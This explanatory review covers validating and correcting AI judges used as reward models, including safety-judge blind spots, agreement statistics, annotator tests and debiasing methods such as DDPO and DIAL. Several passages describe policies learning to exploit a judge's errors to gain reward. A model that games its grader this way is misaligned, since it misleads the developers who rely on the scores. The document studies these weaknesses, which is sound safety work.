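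The policy's own answers worked better as a grader than the strict outside judges. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. They then rewarded the policy for giving an answer on which at least 20 agreed, or for abstaining when there was no such answer. The policy lost only 9 to 11 percent of the capitals and, on average, nearly matched training with the answer key. The method worked less well on one set of questions where the Qwen policy was so overconfident that even when 28 of the 32 answers agreed, they were wrong more often than right. A grader closely related to the policy can therefore still be useful, but its confidence has to be checked against some known answers.

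### Validating a safety judge

A judge's weaknesses may not be visible until a policy trains against it. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose testing safety judges in four stages:

- fix the judge's question and confidence threshold before training
- compare its verdicts with human labels
- track what it misses while a policy trains
- have people audit the final answers

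The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. On a labelled test set, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful replies as safe, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety models missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 replies. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would be expected to miss about three.

During training, the researchers tracked confident misses both as a share of the remaining harmful replies and as a share of all replies to harmful prompts. The distinction matters because a judge's blind spot can account for a growing share of the remaining harm even as harm becomes rarer.

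How safe it was to train against Jev depended on how the researchers used its probabilities. When they used the probability itself as the reward, confident misses became a smaller share of all replies in each of the 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In one run, the share fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent. When the researchers turned the same probabilities into a yes-or-no reward, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs.

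One possible reason is that yes-or-no rewards, like true-or-false rubric verdicts, produce more ties, and the policy learns nothing from ties. With yes-or-no rewards, every answer got the same score in 92 percent of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75 percent when the reward was a probability. The remaining groups had much larger differences in reward. The researchers tested the yes-or-no version of Jev only on Llama, so the effect may not hold for other policies.

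The independent check can also have blind spots. When another safety model, WildGuard, supplied the reward, confident misses did not increase as measured by one reference judge, but as measured by a second they rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one run. Lee, Moon and colleagues therefore recommend using two reference judges, followed by a human check.

Their human audit covered 200 replies from late in two Llama runs. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and a reference judge had flagged, people judged only 13.3 percent to be harmful, so the reference judges had greatly overstated the problem. The audit also found 10 harmful replies among those Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much stronger models, caught only one of them. But these cases were also unclear to people. The two annotators often disagreed, and never both labelled any one of these replies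 harmful.

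## Testing AI labels against human annotators

Before an AI judge replaces human annotators, its developers need evidence that its labels are about as good as the annotators' labels. They commonly report the judge's agreement with humans as a raw percentage, which is easy to understand but hard to interpret because raters can agree by chance. Two raters who label pairs by tossing biased coins will, on average, agree on more than half of them if both coins favour the same option.

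### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their overall share of (A) and (B) verdicts but assigned them to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

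Suppose a judge and an annotator agree on 78 percent of pairs. If each picks the first option half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56. If each picks the first option 80 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.31.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' overall preference 75.3 percent of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9 percent, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance agreement was higher for Gemini-2.5-Pro (about 64 percent) than for GPT-5-Thinking (about 56 percent), probably because Gemini chose the more common verdict more often.

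A low kappa doesn't always mean a poor judge. Suppose a judge and an annotator each err on 12 percent of pairs, independently. They agree on 79 percent of pairs regardless of how often each option is better. But kappa is 0.58 if each option is better in half of the pairs, and 0.33 if one is better in 90 percent of them. Kappa is therefore hard to compare across datasets with different balances.

With preference labels, kappa also depends on how the researcher names the options. Suppose each pair compares a new model's answer with an old model's, people prefer the new model's answer 80 percent of the time, and the judge recognises the new model's style and always picks it. The judge agrees with 80 percent of the human labels. If the answers appear in random order and the researcher records which slot won, each slot wins about half the time and kappa is 0.6. If the researcher records which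 model won, kappa is zero. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes this effect in comparisons between AI judges, where kappa can be low despite high raw agreement because one model wins most of the samples. When one policy wrote both answers, recording whether the longer or shorter one won can expose a preference for length in the same way.

### Disagreement between annotators

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but human disagreement still limits how high any judge can score. Researchers therefore compare the judge's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, found that its judge matched annotators on 86.7 percent of labels (κ = 0.71), while annotators matched each other on 88.9 percent (κ = 0.76). The 88.9 percent figure is based on only 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of more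 than six percentage points, so the true gap could be larger, or the judge could match annotators more often than they match each other.

Comparing a judge's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other is misleading if the judge is scored against their majority vote. If three annotators err independently and are each right about 85 percent of the time, their majority is right about 94 percent of the time. A judge that is as accurate as one annotator, and also errs independently, would match another annotator on about 75 percent of pairs but the majority on about 81 percent. The judge would seem better than the annotators only because voting had removed some of their errors.

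*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares an AI judge with human annotators on conversations about dementia care. Three people compared the answers in each of 400 pairs, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). The AI judge matched their majority on 81.3 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. The judge therefore followed the majority view fairly well, but these figures don't show that it was more reliable than a single annotator.

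Human annotators agree closely on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the ratings of any two correlated at 0.94 or higher. The average of all nine had an estimated reliability of 0.996. Where the AI judges differed substantially from those ratings, noise in the human ratings was unlikely to be the main reason.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

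Neither agreement nor kappa has a standard threshold for replacing human annotators with an AI judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for that decision. It checks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and calculates, for each item, what share of the remaining annotators agreed with the judge and what share agreed with the person left out. The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which its agreement was at least as high as that person's. The annotator's advantage probability is calculated in the same way, so ties count for both.

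Suppose that in 100 pairs, the annotator is closer to the group on 6, the judge is closer on 3, and they tie on 91. The annotator's advantage probability is 0.97 and the judge's is 0.94, so the human advantage is 0.03. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to sampling, is also 0.03.

Ties are common because the judge and the excluded annotator can score differently on only a few pairs. With three annotators and two options, if the remaining two annotators disagree, any label matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the excluded annotator get the same score. Their scores can differ only on pairs where the remaining two agree and the judge and the excluded annotator choose different options.

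The test allows the judge to be slightly worse, because AI labels are cheaper and faster. The researcher sets a margin, ε, for the largest acceptable human advantage, and calculates

t = (human advantage − ε) / standard error

With a margin of 0.10, t = (0.03 − 0.10) / 0.03, or about −2.3. If the true human advantage were as large as the margin, a result this low would occur about 1.1 percent of the time. The annotator did slightly better than the judge, but the true advantage therefore appears to be smaller than the margin. With no margin, t would be 1.0 and the judge would fail.

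The researcher repeats the comparison, leaving out each annotator in turn. Each extra test adds a chance of a false success, and the tests are linked because the same people appear in several groups. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false successes to 5 percent. With three annotators, the procedure sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a win for the judge, as do all smaller ones.

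If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011 and 0.20, the judge wins two comparisons out of three. If they are 0.011, 0.20 and 0.30, it wins none, because the smallest p-value has to meet the strictest limit and 0.011 does not. The judge passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowdworkers, since experts cost more. In their data, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.30, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value the researcher can justify, so a reader can trust the result more if the researcher chose the margin before seeing the labels.

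### Results across tasks

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly all the models and produced the first passes on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered performance in 45 percent of cases.

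No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset that required a choice between two models' answers, which is the task of a feedback model. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68 percent of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 66 percent. The failures are weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts, because a model can also fail when the data are too noisy to show that it is good enough. The dataset had only 120 pairs, most of them labelled by two experts, so the "group" was usually one other person.

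A newer judge, Gemini-3-Flash, has passed on a different comparison task. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), it and three graduate students chose between descriptions of what a part of a language model does. The students didn't know which method had produced each description, and the order was random. Over 50 comparisons, the average advantage probability was 0.897 for the judge and 0.885 for the students. The judge passed against all three students with a margin of 0.15.

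An overall result can hide weaknesses on part of a task. On images of skin lesions, all the tested models passed when they judged colour but struggled with shape. On SummEval, Mistral-7B passed only on factual consistency, even though its scores across the dataset barely correlated with human scores (0.12). The experts had given 89 percent of the summaries the top score for consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would pass too, and Mistral gave it about as often as the experts did.

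To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If one option is the majority label for 80 of 100 pairs, those 80 pairs each get a weight of 1.25 and the other 20 each get a weight of 5, so the two groups count equally. This weighting reduces precision, since the 100 weighted pairs provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

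### When annotators label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test needs annotators who have each labelled many of the same items, but preference data often come from large crowds who label a few pairs each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, and found the separate tests for each annotator far too weak to be informative.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three creators of the original test, adapt the method to such data in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but the same people don't have to label every item. It draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each to form one panel. It then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's label, and measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance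 much as kappa does. The test repeats this hundreds of times with new samples. The judge passes if the drop in agreement from the first panel to the second stays within a margin in at least 95 percent of the samples.

For panels of three, the default margin is

0.1 × (1 − agreement within the human panel)

On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, agreement within human panels was 0.28. The margin is therefore about 0.07, which allows agreement in a mixed panel to fall to about 0.21. The judge's own agreement with people can be as low as about 0.17, because the judge takes part in only two of the three comparisons within each mixed panel. Average agreement rose to 0.33 with Gemini-3.1 Pro in the panel and fell to 0.12, well outside the margin, with Llama-3.1-8B. The result also depends on sampling uncertainty, which caused some judges to fail on other data even though they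 kept average agreement level or raised it.

Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated annotators whose error rates they had set. The test accepted 88 percent of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated annotators with 100 items, and 98 percent with 200 items. It accepted fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate judges. At the same rate of false acceptance, it accepted more of the good judges than the original test did.

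They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges that wrote out their reasoning passed in 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rises to 95 if each model uses its best prompt for each dataset, though picking the best of several results also makes a pass by chance more likely. The task usually mattered more than the model or the prompt. All the models passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

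One image dataset also had reference labels, which made it possible to check whether passing the test indicated accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Designing an audit

A judge that passes on a public dataset may still label the pairs in a particular training run poorly. Developers should audit it on a random sample of pairs written by the current policy and repeat the audit as the policy changes. If the true agreement is 78 percent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points with 100 pairs, four with 400 and two and a half with 1,000.

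The sample must include enough close pairs, because judges make more mistakes on them. The PaLM 2 test included only pairs with a confident human label. Suppose 20 percent of training pairs are close, and the judge agrees with people on 55 percent of the close pairs and 90 percent of the rest. A random sample of 200 would contain about 40 close pairs, which leaves a margin of error of 15 points for that group. Sampling 100 pairs of each kind reduces that margin to 10 points. The auditor must then weight each group by its share of the training pairs, because the raw average of 72.5 percent understates the overall agreement of 83 percent.

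Auditors can use the judge's own probabilities to find close pairs, but the judge may also be wrong about pairs where it is confident, so the rest of the sample has to be random. Someone should also read the disagreements, because an agreement rate counts a serious error the same as a small difference in taste. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge gave it four out of five for robustness, while a human expert gave it one.

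Results should be reported separately for each topic, since a good average can hide failure on medical questions or code. Each topic then needs its own sample, and even 40 pairs leave a margin of error of 13 points, so the size of the audit depends largely on the number of topics. Calderon and colleagues would correct for all the comparisons together, which means 15 tests for five topics with three annotators each.

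Results should also be reported separately for each answer order. Suppose the judge matches people on 92 percent of pairs when the answer people prefer comes first, but on only 64 percent when it comes second. The average is again 78 percent, which hides the judge's strong lean towards the first answer. A swap test would also detect this lean, but it would not show which of the two verdicts matches people's choice.

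The raters should know the subject well enough to notice mistakes. They should work separately and see the answers in random order, without knowing the judge's verdict or which system wrote each answer. A rater who sees the verdict first may lean towards it, which would make the measured agreement too high.

#### Fresh data after tuning

Developers often use an audit's results to improve the judge's prompt. The same pairs then no longer provide a fair test, because the new prompt may suit those pairs in particular. If ten prompts are each right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 80 percent on a sample of 50 pairs by luck alone.

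Wahi gives the example of a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 directories of code, it matched the reference score exactly on 12 of them (80 percent). With the same prompt, it did so on 28 of all 54 directories (51.9 percent). Since the 54 include the 15 used for tuning, the judge apparently matched the reference score on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent.

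Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned on their scores supplied the reference scores for the other 39. The sample of 15 is also so small that a result of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55 to 93 percent. Even the 51.9 percent may be too high, because it was the best result from six versions of the judge, all measured on the same 54 directories.

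The remedy is to set aside some human labels before tuning begins and use them once at the end. If the result leads to another change, the next test needs new labels. Wahi set aside such labels for another system, where a round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. The similar gains are encouraging, but there were only 19 held-out cases, so the gain on them amounts to two cases.

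### Unreliable human labels

All these methods treat human labels as the standard, but people can share a mistake, as the crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies did. Calderon and colleagues prove that on a task with fixed categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect advantage probability, whether or not the majority is right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

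Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge choosing at random could pass once agreement between people fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including images, video and speech, fell below that.

Errors can also enter human labels after people have given them. In one of Wahi's systems, software that processed contract reviewers' comments marked some clauses as compliant when the reviewers had called them violations. An automated optimiser then removed correct tax rules from the prompt to make the system agree with the false labels.

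Human judgement is often the only definition of the goal. If developers replace the human standard with another AI model, that model may share the AI judge's errors, and those errors would go undetected. Low agreement between people can also reveal a fault that developers can fix, such as vague instructions or annotators who lack the knowledge they need. An AI judge that gives consistent labels for a badly defined question hides this fault.

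The better way to handle disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. If annotators make careless mistakes, developers can clarify the instructions, collect more labels per pair or hire experts. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing both the AI judge and the ordinary annotators with that expert. Verifiable claims, such as a date or a program's output, need a factual check instead of a vote, because a judge that disagrees with most annotators may be right.

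If people disagree because they want different things, a majority label discards part of what the developer is trying to learn. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately against each group of annotators. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed the test against the whole pool of annotators when each used its best prompt. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed against all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed against Latinx annotators. For data without group labels, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter test that also fails a judge if it raises agreement by more than the margin, because such a judge would hide real differences of opinion.

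## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

When an audit shows that a judge is biased, the developer can use the human labels from the audit to correct for the bias. AI labels are cheap, so the developer can collect enough of them to measure the judge's average preference precisely. A small human sample then shows how far that average is from what people prefer.

### A simple correction

Suppose a judge compares two styles of answer in 10,000 pairs and prefers style A in 70 percent of them. People label 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. In the 500, the judge prefers A in 71 percent and people prefer it in 63 percent, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is

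AI rate on all pairs − (AI rate on sample − human rate on sample) = 70 − (71 − 63) = 62 percent

Mixing the human labels with the judge's would barely help. If the developer replaced the judge's labels with the human ones in the 500 pairs, style A would still win 69.6 percent of all 10,000 pairs.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 8-point figure, which is based on only 500 pairs. Its precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs, and many patterns of disagreement produce the same 8 points.

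| Only the judge picks A | Only people pick A | Margin of error, corrected rate | Human labels needed for the same margin without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 2.8 points | about 1,200 |
| 14% | 6% | 3.9 points | about 600 |
| 19% | 11% | 4.7 points | about 400 |

The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.3 points. A judge that usually agrees with people therefore more than doubles the value of each human label, but with the judge in the last row, the correction is less precise than ignoring the AI labels. Developers can avoid this loss by giving the judge a weight w between 0 and 1:

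human rate on sample + w × (AI rate on all pairs − AI rate on sample)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. Adding more AI labels hardly helps. With the judge in the middle row, even a million would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

The 500 pairs must be a random sample because the judge's error can vary from pair to pair. Suppose the judge's rate is 14 points too high on close pairs and 2 points too high on clear ones, and each kind makes up half the data. If people label only clear pairs, the corrected estimate is 68 percent instead of 62.

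The correction also applies only to answers like those in the sample. If the judge overrates long answers and the policy learns to write longer ones, the judge's overestimate might grow from 8 points to 15, and subtracting 8 would leave an error of 7 points.

### Correcting the training loss

A corrected average doesn't tell a developer which labels are wrong, but preference training uses individual pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the subtraction to the training loss. Their method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a statistical framework for combining a few true labels with many predicted ones. They call it Debiased Direct Preference Optimization, or DDPO, and it minimises

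average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The first average is over the AI-labelled pairs, and the second is over the human-labelled pairs, which the judge must also label. Each pair has a weight w, which equals 1 if the same model wrote both sets of answers.

Suppose the judge picks A in 70 percent of a certain type of pair and people pick it in 62 percent. If L_A is the loss when the label favours A and L_B the loss when it favours B, then on average

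0.70 L_A + 0.30 L_B − 0.08 (L_A − L_B) = 0.62 L_A + 0.38 L_B

This is the loss for a soft label of 0.62, so the policy aims for a score gap of 0.49 instead of 0.85. (In Direct Preference Optimization, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made it than the starting model did.)

The correction is zero when the judge and the person agree. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, it adds w times the score gap r_A − r_B to the loss, which pushes the policy towards B. This push doesn't weaken as the gap grows, so a policy that could memorise individual pairs could lower the loss without limit. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming bounded scores and a limited range of possible policies.

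If different models wrote the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers, w is the probability of the pair under the first model divided by its probability under the second. This ratio can be extreme for long texts. If the first model gives every token a probability 1 percent higher than the second does, the ratio is about 20 for a 300-token answer and about 390 for a pair of them. A few human labels could then dominate the correction.

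The theory also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that neither model almost never writes answers the other often writes. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

where N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, v measures the complexity of the range of policies, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. Halving the disagreement rate reduces the middle term as much as doubling the number of human labels.

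#### Experiments with DDPO

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues began with labels they treated as correct, flipped 40 percent at random to imitate a judge, and restored the original labels for a random fifth of the pairs. They also tested a real judge, Qwen3-1.7B, using the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs. The policies had 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks.

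| Task | Before preference training | Mixed labels | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The table shows win rates, taken at the lower temperature where the researchers tested two. They are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and graders differ between rows. DDPO beat simple mixing on every task and closed most of the gap to training with only correct labels.

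The first three rows test only random errors, not a systematic bias such as a preference for length. The last row is more realistic, but Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and graded the policies. Because the human-labelled pairs were a random sample of the same data, these experiments hardly test the weights for answers by different models.

A more serious gap is that no policy was trained on only the correct fifth of the labels. In the simple case of estimating a rate, when the judge disagrees with people on 40 percent of pairs, the fully corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. Training a policy is different, but some of DDPO's lead over mixing may come from relying less on bad labels, and a developer could also do that by discarding them.

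#### Following the policy as it changes

DDPO's weights match the human-labelled pairs to the AI-labelled pairs, not to the policy's current answers. The correction therefore remains valid for the original data but doesn't measure the judge's errors on the current answers.

Xia and colleagues' other method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does adjust to the current policy, and it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the judge compares new answers from the policy with answers from the starting model to estimate the policy's win rate. DIPO subtracts the judge's estimated bias from this rate, and gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble answers from the current policy and the starting model.

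Reweighting works only if the human sample contains enough answers like the policy's new ones. Suppose 10 of 500 labelled answers use bullet points, and the policy learns to use them in 60 percent of its answers. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 30 and each of the others a weight of 0.41, so the sample is only about as informative as 28 equally weighted labels. If no labelled answer resembles the new ones, reweighting can't help. DIPO limits extreme weights, which keeps training stable but can leave some bias uncorrected.

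Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO can estimate the win rate as precisely as any regular method, but the proof requires the judge's preferences to converge to human preferences as the amount of data grows. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a judge with a lasting bias.

DIPO's results were weaker than DDPO's. On summaries with randomly flipped labels, the win rate was 66.2 percent with mixed labels, 71.7 percent with DIPO and 85.3 percent with all labels correct. A simpler version of the training method, with a fixed set of pairs and no correction, reached 73.1 percent. Adding a term based only on the human labels raised DIPO to 77.6 percent, which again suggests that the lack of a comparison with training on human labels alone matters.

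### DIAL: calibrating several judges

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to correct the combined judgments of several judges. It ranks chatbots, so it gives a score to each chatbot instead of each answer. Like *BayesJudge*, it models position bias in log-odds. The log-odds that a judge prefers chatbot i to chatbot j are s_i − s_j, plus b if i's answer comes first or minus b if it comes second. Each judge has its own scores s and order effect b.

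Showing a judge some pairs in both orders reveals the position bias b directly, but DIAL can also estimate b when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the log-odds from these three comparisons cancels the scores and leaves 3b.

After removing the order effects, DIAL averages the judges' scores into a consensus. In the version called DIAL-Anc, which anchors the result to the judges, the human scores are

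human score = c × consensus score

and the human comparisons determine only c. With 20 chatbots, a ranking from human labels alone has to estimate 19 differences, while DIAL-Anc estimates one number. Cai and colleagues measure the cost as excess loss, or how much worse a set of scores predicts new human choices than the true human scores would. With n human labels and a correct consensus, the expected excess is about 19/(2n) for human labels alone and 1/(2n) for DIAL-Anc, so each label is worth about 19 times as much.

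If the consensus is wrong, its error adds a fixed amount to the loss that more human labels can't remove. For 20 chatbots, anchoring is better only while this amount times n, the number of human labels, is less than 9. If the error adds 0.01, for example, anchoring helps up to about 900 human labels. A positive c changes how far apart the chatbots' scores are but not their order, so DIAL-Anc keeps any mistake in the judges' ranking.

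An adaptive version, DIAL-Ada, lets the human data change the consensus as well. It minimises

human loss + λ × AI loss

and chooses λ by estimating how well each setting predicts human comparisons left out of the fit. A large λ keeps the result close to the judges' consensus, and a λ of zero uses only human labels.

#### The gain from each human label

In a simulation with 10 chatbots and a correct consensus, the theory predicts that each human label will be worth nine times as much. With 200 or fewer human comparisons, DIAL-Anc reduced the excess loss by a factor of 8 to 14. It also raised Kendall's τ from 0.75 to 0.98. (Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of chatbots that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.) When the simulated judges made errors that violated the model's assumptions, DIAL-Anc did worse than human labels alone unless it had many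 AI judgments, while DIAL-Ada did better than both DIAL-Anc and human labels alone.

To test DIAL, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three sets of human preferences, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The largest set, from Chatbot Arena, covers 20 chatbots and has 5,430 comparisons in which a human picked a winner. With fewer than 800 human labels, the model fitted only to human labels sometimes had no finite solution, for instance because one chatbot had won all its comparisons. DIAL still produced rankings that agreed well with held-out human rankings, which is its clearest practical advantage.

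With 800 or more labels, the gain was much smaller than in the simulation. A simpler method that adjusts the judges' consensus to fit a human ranking improved τ by 0.017 to 0.056 over human labels alone. With 20 chatbots, that improvement puts two to five more of the 190 possible pairs in the right order. DIAL-Ada's τ was within 0.013 of the simpler method's.

A consensus calculated from the judges' verdicts on all prompts can also fail for some users. Cai and colleagues tested whether this consensus fitted human preferences on non-English prompts. With the full set of human labels, they could run the test on 48 random splits of the data, and it rejected the fit in all of them. When they recalculated the consensus from the verdicts on non-English prompts only, the test rejected the fit in none of the 48. The judges' verdicts contained useful information about these prompts, but the much larger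 number of English prompts had obscured it.

DIAL does not train a policy. If a developer used it to compare versions of a policy, each new version would need its own score, and the old value of c would remain valid only if people and judges still differed in the same way. A version that had learned to exploit the judges would get a high consensus score, and DIAL-Anc would include that error in its estimate of human preference. DIAL-Ada could adjust for the error, but only with human comparisons that include the new version.

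### Which people supply the sample

These methods move AI labels towards the judgements of the people who supplied the human labels, so the result depends on who those people are. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues used other people's labels to predict each person's verdicts on pairs of summaries, with and without labels from GPT-4o-mini. Adding the AI labels raised accuracy from 43.7 to 65.3 percent for experts but lowered it from 68.9 to 42.3 percent for crowdworkers. GPT-4o-mini's standard was closer to the experts', so correcting its labels with crowdworkers' labels could move them away from expert judgement.

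### UDA: consensus without human labels

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct judges without human labels. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. The researchers computed a set of Elo ratings for the models from each judge's verdicts. A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison changed the ratings and replaced the plain verdict with a soft label. The network's inputs described the two answers and how closely each resembled the judge's own answer. The researchers trained the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

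They then tested the network on 100 new prompts with human labels, without retraining it. The average spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63 percent, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. UDA also reduced self-preference. Before the adjustment, judges rated their own answers between 21 percent lower and 56 percent higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was from 15 percent lower to 4 percent higher.

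However, the unadjusted average of the ten judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89, better than UDA. A developer who can run all ten judges should therefore probably just average their ratings. UDA may still be useful when only one judge is available.

#### When judges share an error

The researchers' simplified model of UDA shows why it can't correct a shared error. Each judge's new error is

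α × own error + (1 − α) × average error

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose three judges overrate a wordy model by 60, 100 and 140 Elo points, and α is 0.4. Their errors become 84, 100 and 116. The spread falls by 60 percent, but the average error is still 100. The most accurate judge has become worse. If the errors were −100 and 100 instead, they would shrink to −40 and 40, so the method works best when judges err in opposite directions.

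Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. In one experiment, they removed the inputs about the judge's own answer. The spread between judges fell even further, by 66 percent, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, below its level before any adjustment. They call this a "false consensus". The result shows that closer agreement is not enough to validate a correction, though it doesn't isolate a shared bias as the cause.

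UDA's test used new prompts, but the same ten models wrote and judged the answers, so it doesn't show whether the correction would work for a policy trained against these judges. Such a policy could learn to exploit a weakness they all share. New human labels on the policy's current answers could reveal that weakness.
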